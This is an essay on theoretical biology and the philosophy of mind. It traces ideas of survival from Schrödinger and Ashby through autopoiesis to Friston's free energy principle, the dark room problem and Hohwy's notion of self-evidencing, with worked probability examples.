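# Self-evidencing and the claim that an organism's preferred states define what it is

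## What the claim says, and two older ideas of survival behind it (1944 to 2005)

Mammals keep a nearly constant internal temperature, close to 37°C in humans. If the body cools, the animal shivers and looks for warmth. If it overheats, it sweats and looks for shade. In everyday terms, the animal prefers to be near 37°C. A line of thought in theoretical biology and the philosophy of mind holds that such a preference is part of what the animal is, rather than an addition to an already complete creature. Removing the preference would not leave the creature otherwise unchanged, because a human body that settled at 10°C would be dead. The best-known version of the idea comes from the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that the British neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since the mid-2000s. On this view, one can describe anything that lasts as avoiding outcomes that are improbable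 for its kind.

A thermostat, by contrast, remains the same device when its setting changes. Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), used a thermostat set at 37°C as an example of a stable system in *Design for a Brain* (1952). If something pushes the temperature up to 40°C, the device brings it back within limits. He also printed a tracing showing that the temperature follows the new setting when someone moves the control. If someone turns the dial to 20°C, the thermostat regulates at 20°C.

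According to the claim, the animal's preference is constitutive, meaning the animal has it because it could not exist as that animal without satisfying it. The thermostat's preference, if it can be called that, is stipulated by a designer or user, who could replace it without destroying the thermostat.

The set point can move in people too, which weakens the contrast a little. A fever raises the temperature that the body defends, to 39°C for instance, and the patient is still the same person. The range outside which the body fails moves much less, and the claim makes better sense as a claim about that range. Not every inborn preference defines what an organism is, either. A liking for sweet food is as much a product of evolution as sweating is, but someone who loses it goes on living. And a good deal of what people want has no close tie to staying alive. The philosopher Bruineberg, in *Active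 Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, remarks that his metabolic needs do not determine how he will finish a sentence, and that people skip dinner to finish a paper.

### Preferences written as probabilities

The free energy literature restates preferences as probabilities. A model, in the statistician's sense, assigns a probability to each outcome that might occur. Write p(o | m) for the probability of outcome o under model m. The surprisal of the outcome is the negative logarithm of that probability:

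surprisal of o = −ln p(o | m)

An outcome that has a probability of 1 under the model has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If a model of human body temperature gives a probability of 0.95 to a reading between 36°C and 38°C, and one in a million to a reading below 30°C, the surprisal is about 0.05 for the normal reading and 13.8 for the cold one. Bruineberg also uses body temperature as an example, with low surprisal at 37°C and very high surprisal at 10°C. Surprisal depends entirely on the model and is not a feeling. A model of a trout's body temperature, for example, would give 10°C a low surprisal because that temperature is normal for a trout.

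A generative model is a probability distribution, p(o, s), over outcomes o and their hidden causes s, which the system cannot observe directly. When receptors in the skin fire, for example, the hidden cause might be a hot bath or a fever. Summing p(o, s) over all possible causes gives the probability of the outcome, and hence its surprisal. A system with such a model can infer the likely cause of a sensation and predict the sensations an action would probably bring. Some theorists attribute the model to the brain, while others hold that the whole body embodies it.

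Prior preferences are the outcomes that an agent's model treats as probable in advance and that its actions tend to bring about. The same quantity therefore represents both what the agent expects and what it wants. Bruineberg illustrates this with someone standing in a shower. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the water is much too hot, and any further experiment would confirm it. An honest scientist would accept the hypothesis and stop there, but the person in the shower reaches for the tap. In the framework's terms, the model gives being scalded such a low prior probability that the person changes the water instead of revising the expectation. Bruineberg concludes that if the brain resembles a scientist at all, it is a "crooked scientist", one invested in the theory that it is alive.

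Writing a preference as a probability distribution does not make it constitutive, though. An engineer could describe the thermostat's setting as a distribution with a sharp peak at 37°C, calculate the surprisal of every reading, and then move the peak to 20°C, and it would still be the same thermostat. Bruineberg describes an animal's distribution as covering the states it typically frequents and has to frequent, and the constitutive claim depends mostly on the words "has to". Getting from "improbable under this model" to "incompatible with being this animal" requires an account of what it is for an animal to survive. The literature around the free energy principle draws on two such accounts, which developed largely separately. One treats survival as a kind of stability, and the other as a kind of self-production.

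### Survival as stability

Left alone, most things run down. Friction stops their motion, their temperature evens out, and substances that tend to react do so until nothing more happens. Physicists call this end state thermodynamic equilibrium, where entropy, a measure of disorder, is at its maximum. In *What is Life?*, Schrödinger (1944) wrote that living matter characteristically keeps going for much longer than we would expect of an inanimate lump in similar circumstances. Everything an organism does produces entropy and so pushes it toward equilibrium, which is death. It stays alive by getting rid of entropy as fast as it makes it. Schrödinger described the organism as feeding on "negative entropy", meaning that it takes in highly ordered matter as food and returns it degraded.

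His fellow physicists objected to the phrase, and in a note to the chapter he conceded that he would have discussed free energy instead if he had been writing only for them. He meant the thermodynamic quantity, roughly the energy available to do work. Friston's variational free energy has a similar mathematical form, but it is a statistical quantity, an upper bound on surprisal. Schrödinger also accepted a correction from Francis Simon. He had made fun of menus that list the energy content of each dish, and Simon pointed out that the energy matters because the body has to replace the heat it gives off, and giving off heat is how it disposes of its surplus entropy.

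This explains why an organism has to keep working, but not why it works toward one state rather than another. The trout and the human being both hold off equilibrium at quite different temperatures, and a physicist who knew only that both were succeeding could not tell which temperature belonged to which.

Ashby added the missing detail with his idea of essential variables, which must stay within certain limits for an animal to remain alive. He reasoned that because a live horse and a dead one sell for quite different prices, there ought to be an objective way to tell them apart. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one has little effect on him, but he soon dies if his systolic blood pressure falls from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30. The essential variables are also linked, so if a rat's pulse drops to zero, its breathing stops and its temperature falls. Ashby held that naming the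 species is enough to fix the variables and their limits, which comes close to saying that the limits are part of what the species is.

He thought an observer could find the essential variables without knowing any physiology, by starting members of a species from many different initial states and watching what follows. Large changes in the essential variables grow until the animal turns "to something very different from what it was originally", while large changes in other variables fade away. The test depends on what happens after a disturbance, not on how often the animal is in a given state. This difference matters once one writes preferences as probabilities.

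Ashby held that an animal survives as long as its behaviour takes no essential variable outside its limits, and that behaviour is adaptive if it helps to keep those variables inside them. Blood sugar, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When it falls, the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, the liver releases glucose and the animal gets hungry. When it rises, the pancreas secretes more insulin, and the liver, muscles, skin and kidneys remove the excess from the blood. The same definition covers learned behaviour. A kitten may walk straight into a fire the first time it encounters one, but an experienced cat sits where its skin stays comfortably warm and moves as the fire burns up or dies down. Ashby concluded that adaptive behaviour is equivalent to the behaviour of a stable system.

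Ashby built the homeostat to show that a machine could reach stability by itself. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet, and the deviation of each magnet from its central position controlled a current that went to the other three units. Depending on the connections between the units, the magnets either settled at the centre or moved away from it. When a magnet swung out to about 45 degrees, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved that unit to a new connection, whose strength and direction he had taken from a table of random numbers. The switch kept stepping until the magnets came back. The four switches had 25 positions each, which gave 390,625 combinations.

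In one trial Ashby reversed a connection by hand. The machine became unstable, went through three switch positions that failed, and recovered on the fourth. In another he joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing until after the machine was finished. The homeostat settled into a setting that was stable with the fibre attached, and became unstable again when he removed it. An ordinary automatic pilot wired backwards would roll the aircraft over, but a homeostat in its place would in principle have rewired itself. Ashby called this second-order kind of stability ultrastability.

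The homeostat is very different from a thermostat, but its limits are still stipulated, because Ashby decided where the relay would close. Nothing happens to a magnet at 45 degrees apart from the switching, and a different relay could have set the limit at 30 degrees while leaving the machine recognisably the same. A man whose blood pressure falls to 30, however, is in danger of dying. Ashby's definitions do not distinguish these cases, because they refer only to variables, limits and whether the variables stay within the limits.

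Ashby saw no harm in describing any stable system as goal-seeking. A pendulum pushed to the right develops a force to the left, and vice versa, and he wrote that a medieval observer would have said it "seeks the centre". He also quoted the physiologist Ivan Pavlov as saying that every material system, whether a stone or an animal, exists only while its internal forces balance the external ones. A decade later he went further, arguing that any machine going to equilibrium performs an act of selection because it leaves some states and sticks to others, in a passage reproduced by Principia Cybernetica Web, an online encyclopedia of cybernetics. He considered a pendulum hanging straight down the trivial case, and thought living things differed from it in scale.

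Part of that is too strong even as physics. Cosma Shalizi, in his notes *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*, points out that some chaotic systems wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle, though he thinks there is something right in Ashby's idea. Ashby himself doubted whether survival could be the only measure of adaptation. He asked if the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was therefore the better adapted of the two, admitted that the question was hard to answer, and rested his case mainly on simpler creatures. He also left out behaviour that serves the survival of the species. That is a large omission, since a salmon that swims upstream to spawn and die is not keeping its essential variables within limits.

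### Survival as self-production

Schrödinger wrote that exchanging material could not be the essential purpose of metabolism, because one atom of nitrogen is as good as another. But the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose essays on biology appeared as *The Phenomenon of Life* in 1966, based his account of the organism on that exchange.

In the third of those essays, Jonas imagines a God who is a perfect mathematical physicist and tracks every particle in the universe. This God watches particles gather into clusters, such as rocks, stars and organisms, and drift apart again. Jonas thought that tracking particles would not be enough to tell the organisms from the other clusters, because an organism is not simply the matter that makes it up. A rock remains the same rock because its matter stays in place, whereas an organism keeps its form while matter passes through it, and dies if that exchange stops.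 Big Think's *Why organisms are more than machines* gives a plain account of the argument.

Jonas reasoned that if an organism does not last merely because its matter does, it must keep itself alive from hour to hour, and may fail. It is free of any particular batch of matter but always needs to find more. Jonas called this condition "needful freedom". He argued that where there is need, some things are good or bad for the organism itself, whatever an onlooker may think of them.

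A candle flame is a problem for the argument. Like an organism, it keeps its shape while its matter is constantly replaced, and it goes out when its supply ends, yet few people would say a flame has needs. So turnover alone does not give a thing needs, and some further criterion must separate things that only depend on a flow of matter from things that also act to secure it.

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed such a difference under the name autopoiesis, from the Greek for self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components that sustain it, along with a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The standard example is a single cell. Its metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules of the metabolism close enough together to react, so each fails without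 the other. A candle flame is not autopoietic, because it makes neither a membrane nor its own wax.

Maturana and Varela did not at first share Jonas's interest in need. They called living systems machines and saw no use for purpose in explaining them. They described an autopoietic system as a homeostatic one that holds its own organisation constant, which put them nearer to Ashby than their later readers often are. Varela later changed his mind about purpose. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) noted that since Immanuel Kant it had been usual to treat the purposes of organisms as something the observer reads into them. They combined autopoiesis with Jonas's ideas to argue that the organism is "an autonomous center of concern" with purposes of its own.

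The difficulty is that autopoiesis is all or nothing. Suppose one bacterium is in a rich sugar solution and another is in a solution that is running out. Both are producing themselves, so by the bare definition they are doing equally well until one of them stops. The definition provides a norm that favors living over dying, but no basis for saying that a shrinking sugar supply is already bad for the bacterium or gives it reason to swim elsewhere.

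Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, answered this by adding a requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system is sensitive to how close it is to failure. It can tell whether it is drifting toward or away from the boundary of viability, and it acts to reverse a drift toward the boundary before reaching it. Conditions can then be better or worse for the system by degrees, and a bacterium that swims toward sugar is responding to something that matters to it.

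Much of this would have been familiar to Ashby. He required the critical states of an organism, the points at which it begins to change its behaviour, to lie well inside the limits compatible with life, since otherwise the correction would come too late. A machine can therefore have adaptivity alone, and the homeostat had a crude form of it, but it lacked a boundary of viability produced by its own activity. Di Paolo's account takes the boundary from self-production and the regulation from something much like cybernetics. Enactivism, the school that treats mind as growing out of an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, has continued to develop since. Di Paolo and Thompson (2012), in *Enactive Approach*, describe its main developments as extensions of the original autopoietic theory and perhaps departures from it, and count adaptivity among the concepts elaborated in this way.

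### Precariousness

The two ideas of survival differ over what happens when activity stops. Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, uses the example of the control centre of Britain's National Grid. From a basement outside Reading, a partly automated system monitors millions of sensors and keeps the grid at a steady 400 kilovolts. It forecasts demand, adjusts prices and calls up reserves. In a weak sense its operation depends on its success, since it runs on electricity and its backup generators would eventually give out in a long blackout. But its transistors and copper wires would still be there, and it would go on as before once power was restored.

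A living cell breaks down when it is cut off from energy and matter. Its enzymes and membrane are unstable and last only because the cell's metabolism keeps repairing and replacing them. If metabolism stops, the parts needed to restart it decay. Enactivists call a system precarious when its parts or processes would decay without the activity they jointly sustain. Nave says that the cell's existence depends on activity, whereas in the control centre only further activity does.

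Ashby had made a similar observation. When he defined a resting state, he warned that only the variables are at rest, and that a living muscle whose tension never changes is still continually metabolizing. However, his definition of stability did not use this observation. A clock whose spring has run down is at equilibrium, so in his terms it has reached the state it was selecting all along. For Jonas or Di Paolo, a cell that has reached equilibrium no longer exists. *Life as Self-Maintenance*, a philosophical essay on the same contrast, calls the self-maintenance of organisms "of an utterly different quality" from the structural stability of a stone, but acknowledges that explaining the difference has been a puzzle since Plato.

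The line is not perfectly sharp. Bacterial spores can lie dormant for years with almost no detectable metabolism and then germinate, rather like a machine that restarts when its power returns. Machines also rust and leak, but a control centre's regulation of the voltage does not slow its rusting, whereas holding back decay is most of what a cell's metabolism does. An active cell also has to build a spore in advance, and an ordinary bacterium that runs out of resources has no such reserve to fall back on.

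The claim about preferences depends heavily on which idea of survival one starts from. If survival is stability, every stable thing has states it must return to in order to count as stable, and an organism prefers 37°C only in the sense that a pendulum prefers to hang straight down. The claim is then easy to defend, but we learn very little about organisms from it. Defining survival as self-production makes the claim stronger, since only a precarious system has anything to lose. But such a system has to preserve a way of rebuilding itself, and it is far from obvious that a fixed list of variables and limits, or a probability distribution over them, can capture that.

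Friston's principle uses the mathematics of stability, and many of its readers have taken it to establish the conclusions of the self-production tradition as well. Nave objects that this kind of stability could belong to "pendulums and people alike", and that it does not explain why a self-producing agent should be credited with its own continuation. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) make a related argument from the enactive side. They argue that writers who present the free energy principle and autopoiesis as naturally compatible have misread autopoiesis, and that the two theories as they stand are in tension.

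Two questions remain open. Do an organism's preferences define what it is, in a way that a pendulum's resting point and a thermostat's setting do not? If so, does the same hold for systems that do not need to act to keep existing?

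## 2006 to 2013: Friston ties expected states to survival

Ashby argued that an animal's species fixes the limits within which it can live. From 2006 onwards, Friston restated this idea in terms of probability, making the limits part of a statistical model of the animal.

In 2007 Friston and Klaas Stephan illustrated the idea with an imaginary snowflake. An ordinary snowflake drifts with the air and melts when the air is warm enough. A snowflake with wings could fly to colder air and remain a snowflake. Unlike a thermostat, it could not be reset to 20°C, because at that temperature it would be only a drop of water.

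### From persistence to model evidence

The general argument has five steps.

1. An organism that persists occupies only a few of the states it might be in. A human body could in principle have any temperature from far below freezing to hundreds of degrees, but a living one stays near 37°C.
2. The probability distribution over its states is therefore narrow, which means that it has low entropy. This is entropy in the sense used in information theory, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads: H = −Σ p(o) ln p(o).
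3. If the organism is ergodic, its entropy equals its average surprisal over a long period. A system is ergodic when the share of time it spends in each state matches the probability of finding it there at a random moment.
4. Low surprisal under a model is high evidence for that model, since p(o | m) is what statisticians call the evidence that outcome o provides for model m.
5. One can therefore treat the organism as a model that gathers evidence for itself.

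Steps 2 to 4 are mathematics. The formulas in *The emergence of subjective temporality* (Bellingrath, 2024) show that entropy is the probability-weighted average of surprisal, and that ergodicity lets us take the average over time instead. Step 1 is an observation about organisms, and it holds only if we describe their states coarsely. A body at 37°C passes through an immense number of molecular arrangements and probably never repeats one, so its states look few only after someone chooses which variables to describe.

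Step 5 is interpretation. If a meteorologist's model of the local climate gives a high probability to rain, every wet day is evidence for the model, but that doesn't mean the sky is gathering evidence for itself. Friston applies the phrase to organisms because the model describes the organism itself, and the organism's own actions help make the model's predictions come true.

No mortal animal literally satisfies the assumption of ergodicity. Over a long enough period, the average temperature of a human body is that of its surroundings after death. The biologist Stuart Kauffman has also pointed out that life will never make all the possible proteins 200 amino acids long, let alone all the possible organs and organisms. The assumption is more reasonable for a limited set of variables over a limited stretch of a life. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* uses roughly this limited version, stating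 that to live is to revisit some characteristic states over time. Characteristic states are the ones in which we usually find a system of a given kind, which leaves open whether they are also the states it needs.

### A worked example

Suppose a model assigns the following illustrative probabilities to three bands of human body temperature. The surprisals are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

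| Temperature | Probability | Surprisal | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36–38°C | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 38–40°C | 0.015 | 4.20 | 0.063 |
| Anything else | 0.005 | 5.30 | 0.026 |

The last column adds up to 0.11 nats, which is the entropy of the distribution. If the person behaves ergodically, about 980 of 1,000 hourly readings will fall in the normal band, 15 in the feverish one and 5 outside both, and the average surprisal of the readings will also be about 0.11 nats. If the three bands were equally likely, the entropy would be 1.10 nats.

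The readings from a corpse in a mortuary at 4°C all fall in the third band, so the corpse's own distribution has an entropy of zero, lower than the living person's. Low entropy alone is therefore not a sign of life. Under the living person's model, though, each of those readings has a surprisal of 5.30. The argument gives the intended result only if we score every reading against a fixed model, and that model has to be of a living human being.

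### Why free energy stands in for surprisal

An animal could not work out its own surprisal. To find p(o | m) it would have to add up the probabilities of every hidden cause that might have produced what it senses, and outside toy problems there are far too many. Friston (2012), in *Embodied inference and spatial cognition*, calls measuring it "almost impossible". (He usually writes "surprise" for surprisal, and means the statistical quantity.) Variational free energy is more tractable because it depends only on the sensory outcome o, the generative model and a guess about the causes, q(s), which the animal's internal states encode:

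F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)]

Some rearranging gives

F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o | m)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from the correct probabilities of the causes given the outcome. It is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprisal.

Suppose receptors in the skin signal heat, and the only possible causes are a hot bath and a fever. The model gives a joint probability of 0.09 to heat and a bath, and 0.01 to heat and a fever. The total probability of heat is 0.10, and its surprisal is 2.30 nats. If the animal's guess is evenly split between the two causes, its free energy is 2.81 nats. Free energy falls as the guess approaches the correct answer, a 90 per cent chance of a bath, where it reaches 2.30, the lowest value that changing the guess can achieve. To reduce it further, the animal has to change what it senses, for instance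 by getting out of the bath.

Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016), in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, stress that perception can only close the gap between free energy and surprisal, while action can reduce surprisal itself. They describe someone with a temperature of 39.8°C whose internal dynamics adjust until 39.8°C is the expected temperature. This would remove the discrepancy, but the patient would not survive for long, whereas going to the doctor would help.

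Free energy also limits surprisal only under the animal's own model, which may be wrong. Bruineberg and colleagues consider a body that regulates its temperature at 38°C when it needs 37°C. Such a body could fulfill its expectations very well and still be in trouble. Friston also notes that keeping sensations predictable keeps the states that cause them in order only if the sensations leave little doubt about those states. A thermometer stuck at 37°C gives perfectly predictable readings, but they don't help protect the body against a fever.

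### Where the expectations come from

By 2010 Friston had an answer to why an animal's model should favour the temperatures it needs. He held that an organism can be in only a limited range of bodily and sensory states, and that this range defines its phenotype, the form and behaviour typical of its kind. A fish out of water is in a surprising state, in both the everyday and the technical sense, and a fish that often left the water would have high entropy. On this view, valuable states are the states an animal expects to visit often. The animal inherits the basic expectations, and natural selection brings them into line with its phenotype.

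Friston later equated the evolutionary value of a phenotype with the negative of its average surprisal. This looks doubtful, because a mule that lives a long, calm life may have very low average surprisal but leaves no descendants.

He also showed how an expectation can function as a goal. In one simulation, a car has to reach a target on the right-hand slope of a valley, but its engine is too weak to climb the slope directly, so it first has to back up the left-hand slope to gain momentum. Friston gave the car a model that predicted acceleration everywhere except near the target, as though friction were negative elsewhere. The car's actions fulfilled this prediction without any reward for arriving. It rolled around the valley until it came to the target and stayed there.

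The car's expectation was stipulated, though, like a thermostat's setting. Friston could have moved the target and it would have been the same car.

In 2011 Friston made the stronger claim, which Bruineberg and colleagues quote, that an agent is a model of its world rather than something that has one. If so, replacing the model replaces the agent. If an animal's model gave a high probability to some irreversible change, such as its body cooling to room temperature, the animal would act on that expectation and bring the change about. It would then cease to exist in its present form. Any agent that lasts must therefore expect to keep returning to states it has been in before.

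The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in its present form". A caterpillar changes irreversibly into a live butterfly. Either the butterfly is a new agent, or the model has to cover the whole life cycle, in which case an agent can expect irreversible change and survive it. The argument is much more convincing about fatal changes, but then it relies on a prior understanding of which changes are fatal.

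### Steady states and boundaries

Early versions of the principle looked circular. The argument was that organisms must minimise free energy because systems that do not minimise it cannot exist, as the entropy of their sensory states would keep growing. Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, conceded that this was "somewhat tautological" and reversed the argument. He began with systems that exist and have a boundary, and tried to prove that any such system will appear to minimise free energy. This change makes the principle easier to defend but removes some of its explanatory power. If persistence is the premise, minimising free energy describes a system that persists and is no longer a separate cause of its persistence.

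For an organism, persisting means staying in something like a nonequilibrium steady state, in which energy and matter flow through a system while the probabilities of its states stay constant. A bath with the tap running and the plug out can keep the same water level for hours, although no water stays in it for long. If someone turns off the tap, the bath drains.

Let p(x) be the unchanging distribution over the states x of such a system, and let Γ stand for the strength of the random disturbances acting on it. In the simplest case, where Γ and the matrix R below are constant, the average motion of the system at any point has the form

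f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ ln p(x)

The gradient ∇ ln p(x) points towards more probable states, so Γ moves the system towards higher probability and therefore lower surprisal. R makes it circulate among states of equal probability. Friston compares the combination to walking up a mountain by a winding path. From outside, the system seems to seek its characteristic states, but the result applies to a pendulum in a draught as well as to an animal, because p(x) itself describes where the motion tends to lead.

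This still does not say which states belong to the organism and which to its surroundings. For that Friston used the Markov blanket, a concept from the study of probabilistic networks. A Markov blanket is a set of states b that separates internal states μ from external states x. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside:

p(μ, x | b) = p(μ | b) p(x | b)

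Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which influence the internal states but are not directly influenced by them, and active states, which have the same relation to the external states. In a cell, the surface of the membrane would be sensory and the protein filaments beneath it active. Internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket, so one can interpret the internal states as encoding a guess about external causes and calculate a free energy for that guess. This conditional independence is a mathematical property, but calling the internal states a guess is again an interpretation. Friston writes that they "will appear" to engage in inference.

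According to Friston, a candle flame has no Markov blanket, because gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once. That would remove the case that was awkward for Jonas. But blankets are otherwise extremely common: an animal has one, and so do its organs, their cells and the cells' nuclei. Friston asked whether this meant that lifelike behaviour was everywhere, and conjectured that the blankets of living things might be the ones with the lowest entropy. He acknowledged the problem that a petrified stone has low entropy too. He further suggested that living things move widely among their possible states yet keep returning to a limited number of them.

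### A simulated soup

Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles to see whether a bounded cluster would form without anyone designing it. Each particle had a position, a velocity and a chemical state that oscillated chaotically. Particles interacted only within one unit of each other. They repelled each other strongly at close range, and those with similar chemical states also attracted each other, but more weakly. Friction slowed the particles down, and a pull towards the centre kept the soup together. Friston chose a third of the particles at random and made them unable to influence the chemistry of the others.

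At most settings, the particles flew apart, fell back, and were gently jostling their neighbours after about 1,000 simulated seconds. Other settings produced a more crystal-like structure, or collisions so violent that the system never settled and was not ergodic.

Friston ran the soup for 2,048 seconds and recorded which particles came within range of one another in the last 256 seconds. From this record he calculated how strongly each particle belonged to the most interconnected group, took the top eight as the internal states, and worked out their Markov blanket. The eight lay close together with the blanket around them. Its active particles supported its sensory ones, which reminded him of a cell whose internal skeleton supports the receptors in its membrane. All the particles that could not influence others had ended up at the edge of the soup.

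He then looked for signs that the inside of the cluster carried information about the outside. Using the last 512 seconds, he tested how well the chemistry of the eight internal particles predicted the movements of the 82 external ones, and repeated the test with the external movements reversed in time as a control. Five external particles were more predictable than any in the control, a result with a 0.00052 probability of happening by chance. The most predictable particle was the one furthest from the cluster.

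Finally, Friston damaged the cluster by stopping the active, the sensory or the internal particles from influencing the chemistry of their neighbours, and followed each version for another 512 seconds. The undamaged cluster held its shape, but all three damaged versions broke up, most dramatically when the internal particles could no longer affect each other and drifted out through the blanket.

The simulation shows that local interactions can produce a cluster whose shape depends on continuing activity. But Friston chose the inner group's size of eight and built in the pull towards the centre. The statistical link between inside and outside is also weaker evidence of inference than it sounds. Friston mentions the pendulum clocks of the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens, which synchronised through tiny movements of the beam they hung from. He leaves open whether the internal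 particles predicted the distant movements or helped to cause them.

Friston describes the outcome as a simple form of autopoiesis, but it does not meet Maturana and Varela's standards. The cluster made none of its own particles, and all 128 still existed after it fell apart, so it was not precarious in the way a cell is.

### The dark room

If organisms avoid surprisal, an empty dark room should suit them perfectly, because nothing improbable happens there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that anyone who wanted to reduce surprise would stay in such a room and leave as little as possible. He takes the limited appeal of this life as proof that perception and action have some further purpose. Critics raise the same objection to predictive processing, the closely related theory that the brain's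 main function is to reduce errors in its predictions. *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019) defines the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it did nothing but reduce these errors.

Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that the dark room is surprising for a creature like us. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* puts this answer in symbols, distinguishing H[S], the entropy of an agent's states as such, from H[S | m], its long-term surprisal given a particular model. A dark room lowers H[S] but raises H[S | m] for an agent with an inborn aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, because anyone who stays there will soon be thirsty and hungry. The room need not be surprising to every species, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* allows that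 a bat might expect to spend long periods in one.

Friston's reply depends on the constitutive claim that an agent is its model, because the reply works only if the model stays fixed. If a person in the dark room could come to expect thirst, weakness and silence, those expectations would all come true, surprisal would be low, and the person would have no reason to leave. *The Dark Side of the Predictive Mind*, a blog post on the same worry, describes such a creature in its corner, with its "sad, simple predictions" of darkness and lack of food fulfilled. Friston needs a reason why we cannot adapt in this way, and the constitutive claim provides one. A human being whose model did not include an expectation of water would not seek it and would die within days. If that expectation were merely stipulated, a modeller could delete it, and the agent would again have no reason to leave the dark room.

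Suppose instead that the room is warm and someone pushes food and water through a hatch. Most people would still want to get out, although staying would not kill them. To explain this, the theorist has to say that people also expect company, daylight and variety, but the argument from survival gives much less support to those expectations. The constitutive claim therefore deals far better with the bare room than with this one. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* treats the two cases as separate questions: why we do not seek out a senseless environment, and why we actively look for new states. *The Problems with Prediction* likewise treats the dark-room problem as a cluster of related concerns rather than a single argument.

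The philosopher Colin Klein argues in *What do predictive coders want?* that the problem is serious. Attempts to solve it with predictive coding, in which the brain passes prediction errors from level to level, either fit the evidence badly or require calculations that no brain could carry out, he says. He thinks the free energy principle might escape these objections, but only by becoming a highly idealised model that is "literally false to the world". Ergodicity is a fair example of such an idealisation. The charge is not fatal, since the ideal gas model is also literally false and physicists still find it very useful. But it does mean that the principle cannot explain what actually makes a person leave the dark room.

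A critic could go further and call the 2012 reply empty. If a person's model is just a summary of where that person usually goes, then people avoid dark rooms because dark rooms surprise them, and dark rooms surprise them because people avoid them. If everyone loved dark rooms, the theorist would have said that our models expect darkness. The explanation need not be circular for food, water and warmth, because a physiologist can establish what a body needs without observing where the person goes, but there is no such check for most of what people do with an evening.

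Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* with this wider range of behaviour in mind. They argued that an agent could "hack" the goal of minimising prediction error by moving somewhere highly predictable where nothing happens. People dance, ride roller coasters and give money to charity, and some seek out surprise for the thrill. It is hard to see all of this as a way of keeping prediction errors low in the long run.

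Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) defended the principle in *Curious Inferences* by appealing to the long run. They replied that an agent which minimises the error it expects in future will explore, because learning about the world now reduces later errors. The quantity such an agent minimises, expected free energy, was introduced after the work described here. This reply explains why someone might leave the furnished room to see what is outside, but it explains less well why someone would ride the same roller coaster twenty times. Seth (2020) also held that the principle's lasting value lies in the testable hypotheses it leads to, not in any attempt to prove or falsify it. That is a sensible view of a research programme, but accepting it means giving up on using the principle to establish that an organism's preferences define what it is.

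This dispute rests on an older one about whether beliefs alone can move anyone to act. David Hume held that they cannot, and that a desire is always needed as well. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) describe predictive processing as anti-Humean because it explains action by a web of probabilistic beliefs without mentioning desires. They identify the dark room as the main intuition behind the demand to put desires back. If Friston is right about thirst, the expectation of being well hydrated functions as a desire because an animal that gave it up would die, whereas we can drop an ordinary belief, such as that the shop shuts at six, when it turns out to be wrong.

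In *Predictive Processing*, a short note responding to Sun and Firestone, Klein (2020) objected that a theory must get the mechanism right as well as match what people do. In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark offered a mechanism based on precision, the weight a prediction carries against incoming evidence. Some predictions about the state of the body have high precision from birth. When the senses contradict one of these, the animal keeps the prediction and acts to make it true. Other predictions gain precision through repetition, as habits do, or from parents and peers.

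Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, called this answer elegant and "even poetic". They summed it up as a bias towards optimism, in which agents predict full bellies and then act to fill them. But an animal must also predict bad outcomes accurately to avoid them. A hungry hunter who confidently expects to be full by evening must also recognise that staying at home means going hungry, and a bias towards optimism does not explain how one brain keeps the two predictions separate.

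Van de Cruys and colleagues add that high-precision predictions have no fixed ranking. They give the example of a hunger striker, whose conviction, acquired from other people, can outweigh an inborn expectation of food, sometimes to the point of death. So high precision cannot be what makes a preference constitutive. The hunger striker's need for food is as constitutive as anyone's, because he will die if he does not eat, but that need no longer determines what he does.

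## 2014 to 2021: Hohwy names self-evidencing and derives norms from existence

Friston held that an agent is a model of its world, so staying alive resembles confirming a theory. Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University, called this self-evidencing and built an account of agents around it. He took the term from the philosophy of science, where it described an ordinary feature of explanations.

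### The burglar and the footprint

In 1965 the philosopher Carl Hempel called an explanation self-evidencing when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the only evidence available for the explanation. For example, the expansion of the universe explains why light from distant galaxies is redder than astronomers would otherwise expect, and this red shift is a large part of the reason for thinking that the universe is expanding.

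Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science, used the example of someone who sees tracks of a peculiar shape in the snow and infers that a person on snowshoes has passed. Hohwy adapts the example in *The self-evidencing brain* (2016), replacing the walker with a burglar. A householder looks out of the window one morning and sees an unexpected footprint. The best explanation she can think of is that a burglar left it. If a neighbour asks what evidence she has for a burglar, she can point to the footprint.

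This circle is harmless because its two halves are different relations. The burglar produced the footprint, and the footprint supports her belief in the burglar. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance that a burglar came in the night. A burglar would leave a print under the window half the time, and a print would appear there without a burglar on one night in 200. After seeing the print, she should put the chance of a burglar at about 50 per cent.

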